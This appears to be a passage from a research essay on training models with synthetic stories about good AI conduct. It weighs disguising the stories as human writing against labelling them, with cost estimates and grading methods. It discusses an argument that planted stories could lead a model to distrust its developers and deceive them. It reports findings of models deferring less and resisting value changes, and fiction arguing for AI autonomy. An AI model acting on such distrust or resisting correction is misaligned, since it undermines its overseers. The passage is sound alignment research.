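A developer who wants several generators may have to include some weak ones. Niklaus and colleagues tested how much a generator's size matters when rewriting web pages as training text. When a Gemma model with 270 million parameters rewrote pages as maths problems, a model trained on the results scored 13.80 on general tests. The score was 15.31 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.76 with a 27-billion-parameter one, so beyond a certain size a larger generator did not help. A more complicated rewriting prompt needed a more capable generator, with the score rising from 13.72 at 1 billion parameters to 14.58 at 4 billion.

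These scores measure knowledge and reasoning, not conduct. Writing a 1,900-word story with consistent characters is also harder than turning a web page into a maths problem, so the minimum size for fiction is probably higher.

Even strong models do not reliably write good fiction. Hyperstition AI's 2026 Unslop contest required a model to write each story from a single prompt, with no later editing. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reports a first impression that the results were not slop but not especially good, and adds that much human fiction is no better. ChatGPT rated the same work very highly, which is another reason not to let a model be the only judge of which stories to keep.

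Polishing can also remove useful repetition. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. They varied the documents' subjects but repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" to strengthen the association. An editor who wanted to hide the documents' origin would remove these repeated phrases.

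Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not compare repetitive documents with more varied ones, so the repetition may have had no effect. In *Believe It or Not*, variety helped models apply what they had learned. A reasonable compromise is to vary the wording and the plots while keeping the AI character's reasons the same.

Adding synthetic text can also affect the trained model's general ability. Tice and colleagues gave their post-trained models seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The model trained on ordinary web text averaged 49%. Models also trained on documents about aligned AI averaged 45% if the documents appeared throughout training and 47% if they appeared only near the end. Some of this difference could be chance, because each version was trained only once. If concealment makes stories longer without adding instruction, the developer will need more synthetic tokens, and any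 loss of ability could grow.

### How each technique can change the lesson

Models trained on documents from different generators may learn different things, even when the generators were given the same instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave one template to three generators and trained a separate copy of Llama on 1,000 documents from each. They scored the copies on 26 questions about situations that affect animals, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes.

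| Generator | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |

They suggest that generators optimised for speed or reasoning may produce text with less ethical nuance than one optimised for following a wide range of instructions. They did not test this explanation and trained only one model per generator. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so its grades may have favoured the model trained on its own writing. If the differences are real and a pool averages them, an equal pool of the three would score about 41%, nearly six points below the best generator alone.

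A generator may also put unrequested messages in a story. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a commenter quotes the writer Gwern's view that many of the entries were subtle allegories about chatbots, typically about the powerlessness of AIs and the moral case for giving them more autonomy. Gwern thought most of the judges had missed this.

Other readers disagreed with Gwern. One found no allegory in "The Tallyman", a story Gwern had cited, and another agreed that its title character stood for an AI but could not find the moral. Gwern is one reader and did not compare the stories with human ones, so this interpretation is weak evidence about generators in general. But it points to a gap in any check that covers only a character's conduct, because an AI character could do everything the outline requires in a story that presents the limits on its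 freedom as unjust.

Paraphrasing a story can keep a character's action but change the reason for it. In the draft about the invoice paid twice, the agent reports its mistake to the accounts manager because she needs to know before the money leaves the account. A paraphraser might write that the mistake was bound to come out, which would make the agent seem to report it only because it expects someone to catch it. This matters because the reasons a model reads for a behaviour can change what it does in other situations, as the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* showed.

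Small error rates add up over several passes. If each pass damages the character's reasons in 3% of stories, three passes will damage them in about 9% (1 − 0.97³), or roughly 1,050 of 12,000 stories. Nobody has measured how many damaged stories would spoil the lesson, but a 2% change to the finetuning examples was enough in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues.

Human editors are more likely to change a story's conflict. A story about resisting temptation needs a temptation, and a story about fairness usually needs someone who treats people unfairly. Silverbook's team had trouble with stories about avoiding racism and minimising existential risk because the obvious villains were a racist and someone trying to end the world. Editors may also want to make the AI character more ambivalent, as protagonists in human fiction often are, but this could teach the model to be less committed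 to good conduct.

Conflict can be useful if the story makes clear why the AI chose as it did. The aligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, and the researchers suggest that a model may learn more from such examples than from never encountering the situation. But the explanation is easy to lose, because it looks like the unnecessary exposition that professional editors tend to cut. Without it, the reader may not be able to tell whether the AI is honest or only waiting for a better opportunity.

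Human-written fiction contains AI characters that the developer did not design. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a funding proposal for Hyperstition AI, Silverbook guesses that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of fiction about AI. If he is right, the developer would have to screen about 40,000 such stories to find 12,000 with a well-behaved AI.

Results from Tice and colleagues give some idea of the effect of leaving the bad examples in. A base model trained on aligned-AI documents and ordinary web text chose the misaligned option in 9.2% of the article questions, compared with 4.2% when most other writing about AI was removed from the web text. The aligned documents therefore accounted for most of the improvement in both cases, though removing the other writing also helped. That writing included journalism and research, so fiction alone may have a smaller effect.

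A realistic setting limits what an AI character can plausibly do. An agent that pays suppliers for a builders' merchant can admit a mistake, but it will rarely have the chance to take over a company or escape its developers' control. If the developer wants to influence how an AI behaves in such situations, some of the stories should include them, even if this makes the settings less ordinary.

Stories made to look human-written should also make clear that the character is an AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents claiming that AI assistants naturally develop compassion for animals with documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The model trained on the documents about AI was noticeably more compassionate. By the same reasoning, replacing an AI assistant with a clockwork servant might make a story resemble older fiction but make its lesson less relevant to the trained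 model.

### Checking the stories after the last edit

Editing can change the lesson a story teaches after the first draft has been checked. The developer should therefore grade the AI character's conduct again after the last edit and after any later change.

Before generating a midtraining document, Google DeepMind's team decides which trait the document should show, what the model does that shows it, and how the reader learns why the action reflects that trait. These three questions would also make good grading criteria. A grading model can answer them from the finished story without seeing the outline, and a program or another model can then compare its answers with the outline. Hiding the outline matters because a grader that knows the intended reason may find it in a story where it is no longer clear.

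The grader should come from a different model family than the generator and the reviewer, so that it is less likely to miss the same problems. It should also answer a broader question, such as what the story implies about how much freedom AIs should have. People can then read a random sample of the final stories. If they find no serious problems in 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stories have serious problems those readers would recognise.

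The developer can test how disguising the stories changes what a model learns by training small copies of the model, some on the original stories and some on the disguised ones, and comparing how they behave. Reading the stories cannot show this. Asking the copies to describe good conduct is not enough, because Google DeepMind's early midtrained models got better at naming the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The team found it more useful to have another model spend five turns trying to make the tested model violate a particular trait, adjusting its pressure as the conversation went on.

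The developer should also test whether the model learned anything unintended. On questions about AI and human decisions, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's compassionate models seemed to defer less to people and were more reluctant to accept changes to their values. But they showed no significant change on a standard test of corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept human correction. A developer who used only one of these tests could misjudge whether the documents had made the model harder to correct.

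### A budget for 12,000 stories

A set the size of Anthropic's later one has 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens, or 22.5 million words at 0.75 words per token.

*Believe It or Not* reports that 20 million tokens of synthetic documents cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At the same rates, one draft of 30 million tokens would cost $120 or $24. The paper does not specify whether its figures include the revision step. Newer models may have different prices, and long stories may need longer prompts.

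Silverbook's estimate is higher. He expected to generate about 300 million words of fiction for $7,000, or $525 for 22.5 million words, which is still cheap for a first draft. Hyperstition AI prompts a model repeatedly to build each book, so it probably pays for more tokens than appear in the finished text.

The cost of a critique and rewrite depends on how much the reviewer has to read. Suppose a leading model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and the reviewer receives 10,000 tokens of guidance with every story. For 12,000 stories, it would read 30 million tokens of stories and 120 million tokens of guidance, which would cost $750. Writing the new versions would cost another $750. Some companies charge less when the same guidance appears in many prompts, which would lower the bill.

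Following Google DeepMind's advice to keep the most expensive model for this step would also save money. At the assumed prices, drafting with the leading model would cost at least $750, so using GPT-4.1 Nano for the drafts would cut the combined bill by about a third, from $2,250 to about $1,520.

Human editing costs far more. If an editor earns $40 an hour and edits 1,000 words an hour, each word costs 4 cents. Editing all the stories would then cost $900,000 and take 22,500 hours, more than 11 years of full-time work for one person. Each additional cent per word would add $225,000.

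| Step | Source of the price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One draft with GPT-4.1 Nano | Published figure, scaled up | $24 |
| One draft with Claude Haiku 3.5 | Published figure, scaled up | $120 |
| One conduct check by a leading model | Assumed | $210 |
| One critique and rewrite by a leading model | Assumed | $1,500 |
| Human editing of 1% of the stories | Assumed | $9,000 |
| Human editing of every story | Assumed | $900,000 |

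The cost estimate for the conduct check is based on an assumed verdict of 200 tokens per story. If the developer discards a fifth of the stories at the end, it has to start with 15,000 to keep 12,000, which raises the cost of every earlier step by a quarter.

Editing a 1% sample means editing 120 stories, or 225,000 words. The other 11,880 stories improve only if the developer uses what the editors learn. For example, the editors could list the faults they find, and a model could then look for those faults in the remaining stories. Reading 120 stories would probably reveal any fault that affects at least 5% of the set, since the chance of missing it is at most about 0.2%, but there is an 89% chance of missing a fault that affects one story in 1,000.

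The sample is also slightly larger than the one Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used to train their editing model. Generating 20 versions of every story to choose from, as they did with their drafts, would produce 600 million tokens and cost $2,400 at the Haiku 3.5 rate. With the human editing, the total is $11,400, a little over 1% of the price of editing everything by hand. Training the editing model and scoring its versions would cost extra, and the results would probably be worse than human editing.

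Commissioning human fiction is the most expensive option. At an assumed 10 cents a word, 12,000 new stories would cost $2.25 million. Reducing the synthetic and human sets to 500 stories each would lower this to about $94,000, but would work only if 500 stories are enough to teach the conduct. Licensing existing stories could cost less.

The cost of realistic settings depends mostly on research. Paying a person $40 an hour to spend four hours checking the facts for each of 300 workplaces would cost $48,000. A model can compare the finished stories with the fact sheets for much less.

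These costs grow with the size of the corpus, so it helps to add synthetic text late in training, when less may be enough. When Tice and colleagues used aligned-AI documents throughout training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. When they instead added about 500 million tokens of documents at the very end, roughly a tenth as many, the rate was 15.2%. Generating those 500 million tokens would cost $2,000 at the Haiku 3.5 rate, but human editing at 4 cents a word would cost $15 million, so concealment by hand is feasible only for a small set of stories.

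Staff time may cost more than any of the computing. Google DeepMind's team needed many weeks of full-time work before midtraining gave positive results, and their early attempts often made the model much less capable. A developer who adds several techniques at once will also find it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

The table uses the same prices for a set of 30 million tokens. It leaves out staff time and repeated training runs.

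| Technique | Signal it removes or weakens | Effect on quality | Effect on control | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several generators | Habits of a single model | Falls if some generators are weak | Generators may teach different lessons | $24 to $750 per draft |
| Machine paraphrase | Overused words and watermarks | May remove useful repetition | Can blur the character's reasons | About $120 per pass with Haiku 3.5 |
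| Critique and rewrite | Faults the reviewer looks for | One round can help a lot; a second may not | Can correct the lesson or change it | About $1,500 per round |
| Human editing of every story | Clichés, exposition and vague detail | Better prose, but possibly less instruction | Can add conflict or cut the reasons for a choice | About $900,000 |
| Human editing of 1%, then an editing model | Some of the same faults | Probably less improvement than full human editing | Can repeat one mistake across the corpus | About $11,400, plus training and scoring |
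| Human-written fiction | Clues from order and subject | Adds variety but dilutes the instruction | Brings in misbehaving AIs unless screened | About $94,000 for 500 new stories or $2.25 million for 12,000 |
| Realistic settings | Mistakes about the world | Adds detail, which may be wrong | Leaves fewer high-stakes choices | About $48,000 for 300 settings |

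## Objections to concealment, and the alternative of labelling

Even a developer who can use these techniques may have reasons not to hide where its stories came from. A later model might infer that its developer trained it on disguised text, and auditors may need to know who wrote the stories. The developer could instead label the stories as synthetic, which is easy and honest but could change what the model learns.

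### The argument that planted stories could backfire

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a June 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues in four steps that planted stories could turn a model against its developers. The author calls the argument speculative and expects the stories to work well for moderately capable models. The danger comes with models that have high situational awareness, meaning they understand what they are and how developers train and test them.

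1. A capable model can recognise the stories as fabricated.
2. It will build them into its picture of the world differently from real documents, much as the model in the alias experiment learned less from unreliable definitions.
3. As it becomes more aware of its situation, it will notice how much artificial text its training contained, and the gaps where developers left things out.
4. Its personality has to fit these observations, and the character that fits best may be one that distrusts its makers.

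The author illustrates the last step with a fable. Parents who decide that some knowledge is too dangerous for their children teach them a false picture of the world. A child finds out, comes to resent the parents and fights to free other children. The author suggests that a model could take on the child's role, partly because its training text also includes real discussions of how to control AI. It would then be prone to deceiving its developers.

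The fourth step relies on the same mechanism as the stories themselves, in which a model takes on a character from its training text. A developer who expects the stories to work therefore can't dismiss this step outright. The idea that models draw broad conclusions about themselves from narrow training also has some support. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, teaching Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions could teach it that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. But the argument does not establish which character a model would take on, since fiction also contains grown children who understand why their parents chose gentle books for them.

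Disguising synthetic stories might keep a model from detecting that they were planted. But if the model later detected the disguise, it would have evidence that the developer had hidden the stories' origin as well as planted them. Disguise also can't hide the gap left when a developer filters out most writing about AI, as Tice and colleagues did for some of their models. The model could detect that gap even if every added story seemed human-written.

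### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the essay objects that no experimental evidence supports the resentment it predicts. The commenter thinks a model is less likely to resent stories that gave it a good character than to resent later training that it started without one. The author agrees that the evidence is weak, but fears that a distrustful character could last through post-training, as the effects of early training on aligned-AI documents do.

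The same commenter challenges the second step, because in *Believe It or Not* how credible the documents seemed made little difference. The author answers that belief in the most implausible claims was brittle, and that models with a firmer grasp of the world might represent synthetic stories in the same way. They add that a popular science fiction novel has support elsewhere in the corpus that a planted story probably lacks. Tests on larger models have so far given the author's answer little support, though they used far less synthetic text than story training might.

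Another commenter questions the third step. A model that becomes aware of its situation only at the end of training would have to recall the stories in detail and reason about them. By then it would also have trained on many other synthetic documents, with no obvious reason to single out the stories. The stories would have served their purpose if they gave the model a good start before RL. The author accepts that the model needs either early awareness or detailed recall, and suggests how recall might happen. A base model has no settled personality and so does not reflect on its data, but it may still represent real and synthetic documents differently. The personality that emerges in post-training could then use those representations to reason about how developers made it.

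Models can recover some of this information with help. In *Believe It or Not*, a second model that did not know the planted fact talked with the finetuned model for four turns to help it identify what it had recently learned. This often worked better than a single question. But the planted topic was unusually prominent after such a short finetuning run, and stories scattered through a much larger corpus should be harder to recall.

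The researchers also tested whether a planted belief weakens when the model later learns about the method. Putting a blog post about SDF in the model's prompt did not weaken the belief. Telling a model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense, weakened most beliefs only slightly. These tests measured belief in a claim, whereas the essay is about trust in the developer. To test the essay's claim, researchers could train one assistant on disguised stories and another on labelled ones, tell both how the stories were made, and measure how often each deceives its developer.

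Another reply is that synthetic data has many ordinary uses, such as teaching models about machine learning research, and that practical limits shape every corpus, so a model would have no natural standard to compare its training data with. The author thinks that exercises meant to improve a skill differ from documents that seem to be about the world. A model could reasonably treat those documents as evidence of what is real and what its creators intend.

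Both sides agree that a developer could tell the model what the stories are for. The commenters say that nothing requires the developer to lie, and the author supports doing so as a low-effort measure. Another commenter proposes a useful test for any such explanation, which is whether it still works when the model knows that the developer gave it to influence the model.

### What a disguise would misrepresent

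Disguising a story's origin can mislead a model without any false statement, even if the story is openly fictional and so not a lie. If a developer removes phrases a generator overuses so that the model will take a story for human writing, and the model does, the developer has deliberately caused a false belief. If the developer made the same edit only to add variety, the false belief would be a side effect. The developer could openly give variety as its reason without undermining the edit, but admitting an intent to mislead would defeat the purpose.

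Disguised stories could also mislead as a group. Twelve thousand apparently human stories about kind AIs suggest that many people imagine AIs this way. If a few generators wrote them all from one company's outlines, a model trained on them has a mistaken picture of what people think about AI. This may matter more than who wrote any one story, because people's views of AI affect how a model should expect them to treat it.

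### The case for honesty towards AI systems

The published arguments for honesty rest mostly on the practical value of trust. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers a future AI whose goals differ from its developer's. The developer might offer it computing time or money for causes it favours in return for evidence about its goals. The AI would have good reason to suspect that the offer was another test, since developers control what it sees and often test it with invented scenarios. Finnveden adds that some deception might be morally wrong if AIs have interests that matter, but this is not his main argument.

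He proposes that developers never deceive AIs about such deals, that they adopt a special string of text and always tell the truth where it appears, and that they compensate AIs that are harmed by helping developers. None of this rules out disguised fiction, and the rule about the string explicitly exempts pretraining. A fake news report about a company keeping its promise to an AI would be harder to defend, because he wants AIs to be able to trust evidence that people will treat them well.

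Finnveden also describes a middle course, in which a developer tells AIs that some of what they have seen on a topic is false or misleading, without saying which parts. He would no longer call this deception. He has in mind false information about weapons and tests of a model's conduct. By the same standard, a developer could disguise individual stories while disclosing that its training data contains machine-written fiction about AIs.

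Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, develops the proposal into rules for an imaginary company. The rules allow false statements in pretraining data, but forbid the company to tamper with the data to exaggerate how well it follows the policy. To trust the policy, a model needs evidence that the company really adopted it, and public discussion online could provide this. A company could fake the discussion, but the authors think it plausible that advanced models will be able to tell real online conversations from synthetic ones.

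If a company can produce stories that its own model cannot tell from human writing, it may also be able to fake conversations with the model. The model would then have less reason to trust a genuine discussion. This objection applies even if every disguised story is harmless fiction and the model never resents the disguise. The company could promise to disguise only fiction, but the model would have to trust that promise.

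Later models may also learn about the practice. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* reports that after the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 answered a question about him with a long rant that ended by saying it hated him. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that models can pick up attitudes from public writing about earlier models, including models built by other companies. If a developer publishes its methods for disguising stories, later models will probably be trained on the description.

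### What auditors and other users need

Hiding a story's origin from a model can also hide it from people. Outside auditors may want to know whether a model's good conduct comes from planted stories, and quirks in synthetic documents can help them find out. In *Believe It or Not*, such quirks often caused questions about surprising beliefs to expose the planted fact. The researchers recommend removing the quirks from models built to test auditors, because the quirks make the test too easy. Removing them from a product's training data would make a real audit harder.

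The stories could also mislead anyone who reuses them. A researcher might use them as the human-written sample in a study of AI-text detectors, or another developer might count them as human writing when balancing a corpus.

A private provenance record can solve these problems without adding anything to the training text. For the story about Dunmarrow Supplies, the record would include the generator model's name and version, the brief, the world description, every draft, the changes made by each reviewer or editor, and the names of the models trained on the story. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, can identify an exact copy but changes if someone alters a single character. The record also needs the full text so that an auditor can search for near matches. Five versions of all 12,000 stories would take up less than a gigabyte.

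Forethought proposes similar record-keeping for communication with AIs. Its imaginary company logs every authorised use of its honesty tags, has an officer review these uses each quarter, and reports on compliance in the model card, a public document about the model. It also keeps the prompts from experiments that deceive a model. A developer of training stories could state in the model card how many synthetic stories it used and why, give auditors the full record, and include that record with any copy of the stories.

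Keeping a private record does not answer the objections about honesty towards the model, because the trained model cannot consult it. The developer could show the model the record after training, so that it would at least learn about the stories from the developer. Whether the model believed the record would again depend on how much it trusted the developer.

### Stating openly what the stories are for

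A developer can put a sentence at the top of each story, such as "A language model wrote this story to show how an AI might behave well." The developer can also explain the stories in separate documents, or tell the assistant about them during post-training. Anthropic already states publicly that Claude uses its constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data.

The backfire essay considers the constitution a good example of honest training data, because it tries to change Claude's ethical principles and not its beliefs about the world. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, and says it tries to explain its reasoning so that Claude can understand and ideally agree. Li and colleagues also used documents that openly discuss a model's intended values. Developers can therefore train on synthetic text and still be honest, and the work of Kutasov and colleagues shows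 that a story can improve a model's conduct even when it is clearly fictional.

Labels that warn against a text have had surprisingly little effect on what models learn from it. Besides the short header described earlier, *Believe It or Not* tested a longer one that listed the false parts and another that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Except on the most absurd claims, these worked no better than the short header, and neither did similar warnings in chats. A friendly label on a story about good conduct seems unlikely to interfere with learning more than these warnings did, though nobody has tested one.

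Another informal test at first seemed to show that some labels work better than others. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, on LessWrong, reported that naming a known fiction author as the source of a false document reduced a model's belief in it much more than a flat denial did. After a commenter pointed out that the model might just have learned to reject that one claim, gabeorosan agreed that the phrasing explained much of the effect.

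Labels may also be too weak to teach the model that a story is fiction. When researchers trained models on documents marked as fictional at the start and end, the models later identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. When the researchers instead left out the labels and used a trained module to edit the parameter updates that the documents produced, the rate rose to about 91%. They suggest using this method to train models on examples of bad conduct without the models adopting it. With stories about good conduct, a developer would want the model to know that the events are fictional but still learn from the conduct, and the module might prevent that learning along with the false belief.

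The wording of a label could also matter. An instruction to pretend that a claim was true completely prevented the model from believing the claim in chats, but only partly prevented it when the researchers put the instruction in documents. A label on a story should therefore describe the text rather than ask the model to play a part.

A developer could also use labels to test whether disguise is needed, by training one copy of a model on plain stories and another on the same stories with a 20-token label on each. For 12,000 stories, the labels would add only 240,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total. If the copies behaved equally well after several training runs, stating the stories' origin would have done no measurable harm, and it would be hard to argue that subtler clues to their origin do.

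### Tags that the model reads but does not predict

A tag is a shorter label, usually the same few tokens at the start of every document. The one in *Believe It or Not* was masked, meaning that the model did not train on predicting it. If the tag takes up the first m tokens of a document with T tokens, training lowers

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from m + 1 to T.

The model still predicts the rest of the document from the tag, so it learns to raise the planted topic mainly after the tag. When the researchers removed the mask so that the model also learned to predict the tag, the model's belief in the claim fell on some tests, especially those about the claim's indirect consequences.

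Researchers at Apollo Research dropped the tag to make the planted fact more prominent, which was also why they sometimes left out web text. The tag never appeared in their test tasks, so tying the fact to it was unhelpful, and the fact seemed more generally available without it.

Developers of training stories have a similar reason for caution, since a model trained on tagged stories might learn to expect kind AIs mainly after the tag. They want the model to behave well in ordinary work, where no tag appears. The planted beliefs did persist without the tag, so this may not happen. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving the tag off a random share of the stories, or avoid it by keeping the label in the provenance record and explaining the stories in separate documents.

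Training can give a tag a meaning that affects how a model treats the text inside it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes models trained to accept false facts placed inside a tag in the system prompt. The researchers measured how strongly a model's activations marked a statement as false. For false statements inside the tag, the score fell from 1.46 in the original model to almost zero in the trained ones. For those outside the tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The tag had a strong effect, but the training also made the models more accepting of false statements outside it. A developer who trains a model to treat tagged stories differently would need to check whether its treatment of untagged text has changed too.

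### Labelling conduct instead of origin

In conditional pretraining, labels indicate what kind of text follows. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a version that labels stories about AI as "good" or "bad". The model learns what each kind of story is like, and the developer then trains it to avoid the conduct in the bad ones. Filtering has to catch roughly 90% of the harmful stories to work, according to the article, whereas a model trained with labels may recognise similar stories that nobody labelled.

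This approach would keep human-written fiction about dangerous AIs in the corpus, so it would avoid the gaps that the backfire essay warns about. It also does not depend on who wrote a story. But the article cites no experiment with such labels on stories, and it quotes Alexander Turner, who studies self-fulfilling misalignment, as calling the problem itself still "pretty hypothetical".

The labels could also reveal the stories' origin by accident. If nearly all the "good" stories are synthetic and nearly all the "bad" ones are human-written, a model could learn to associate good conduct with the style of synthetic text. The "good" label would then indicate a story's origin as strongly as its subject did in the earlier example of mixing, and the "bad" label would suggest a human author. The developer could weaken this link by adding human-written stories about well-behaved AIs and by generating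 stories about badly behaved ones, labelled "bad".
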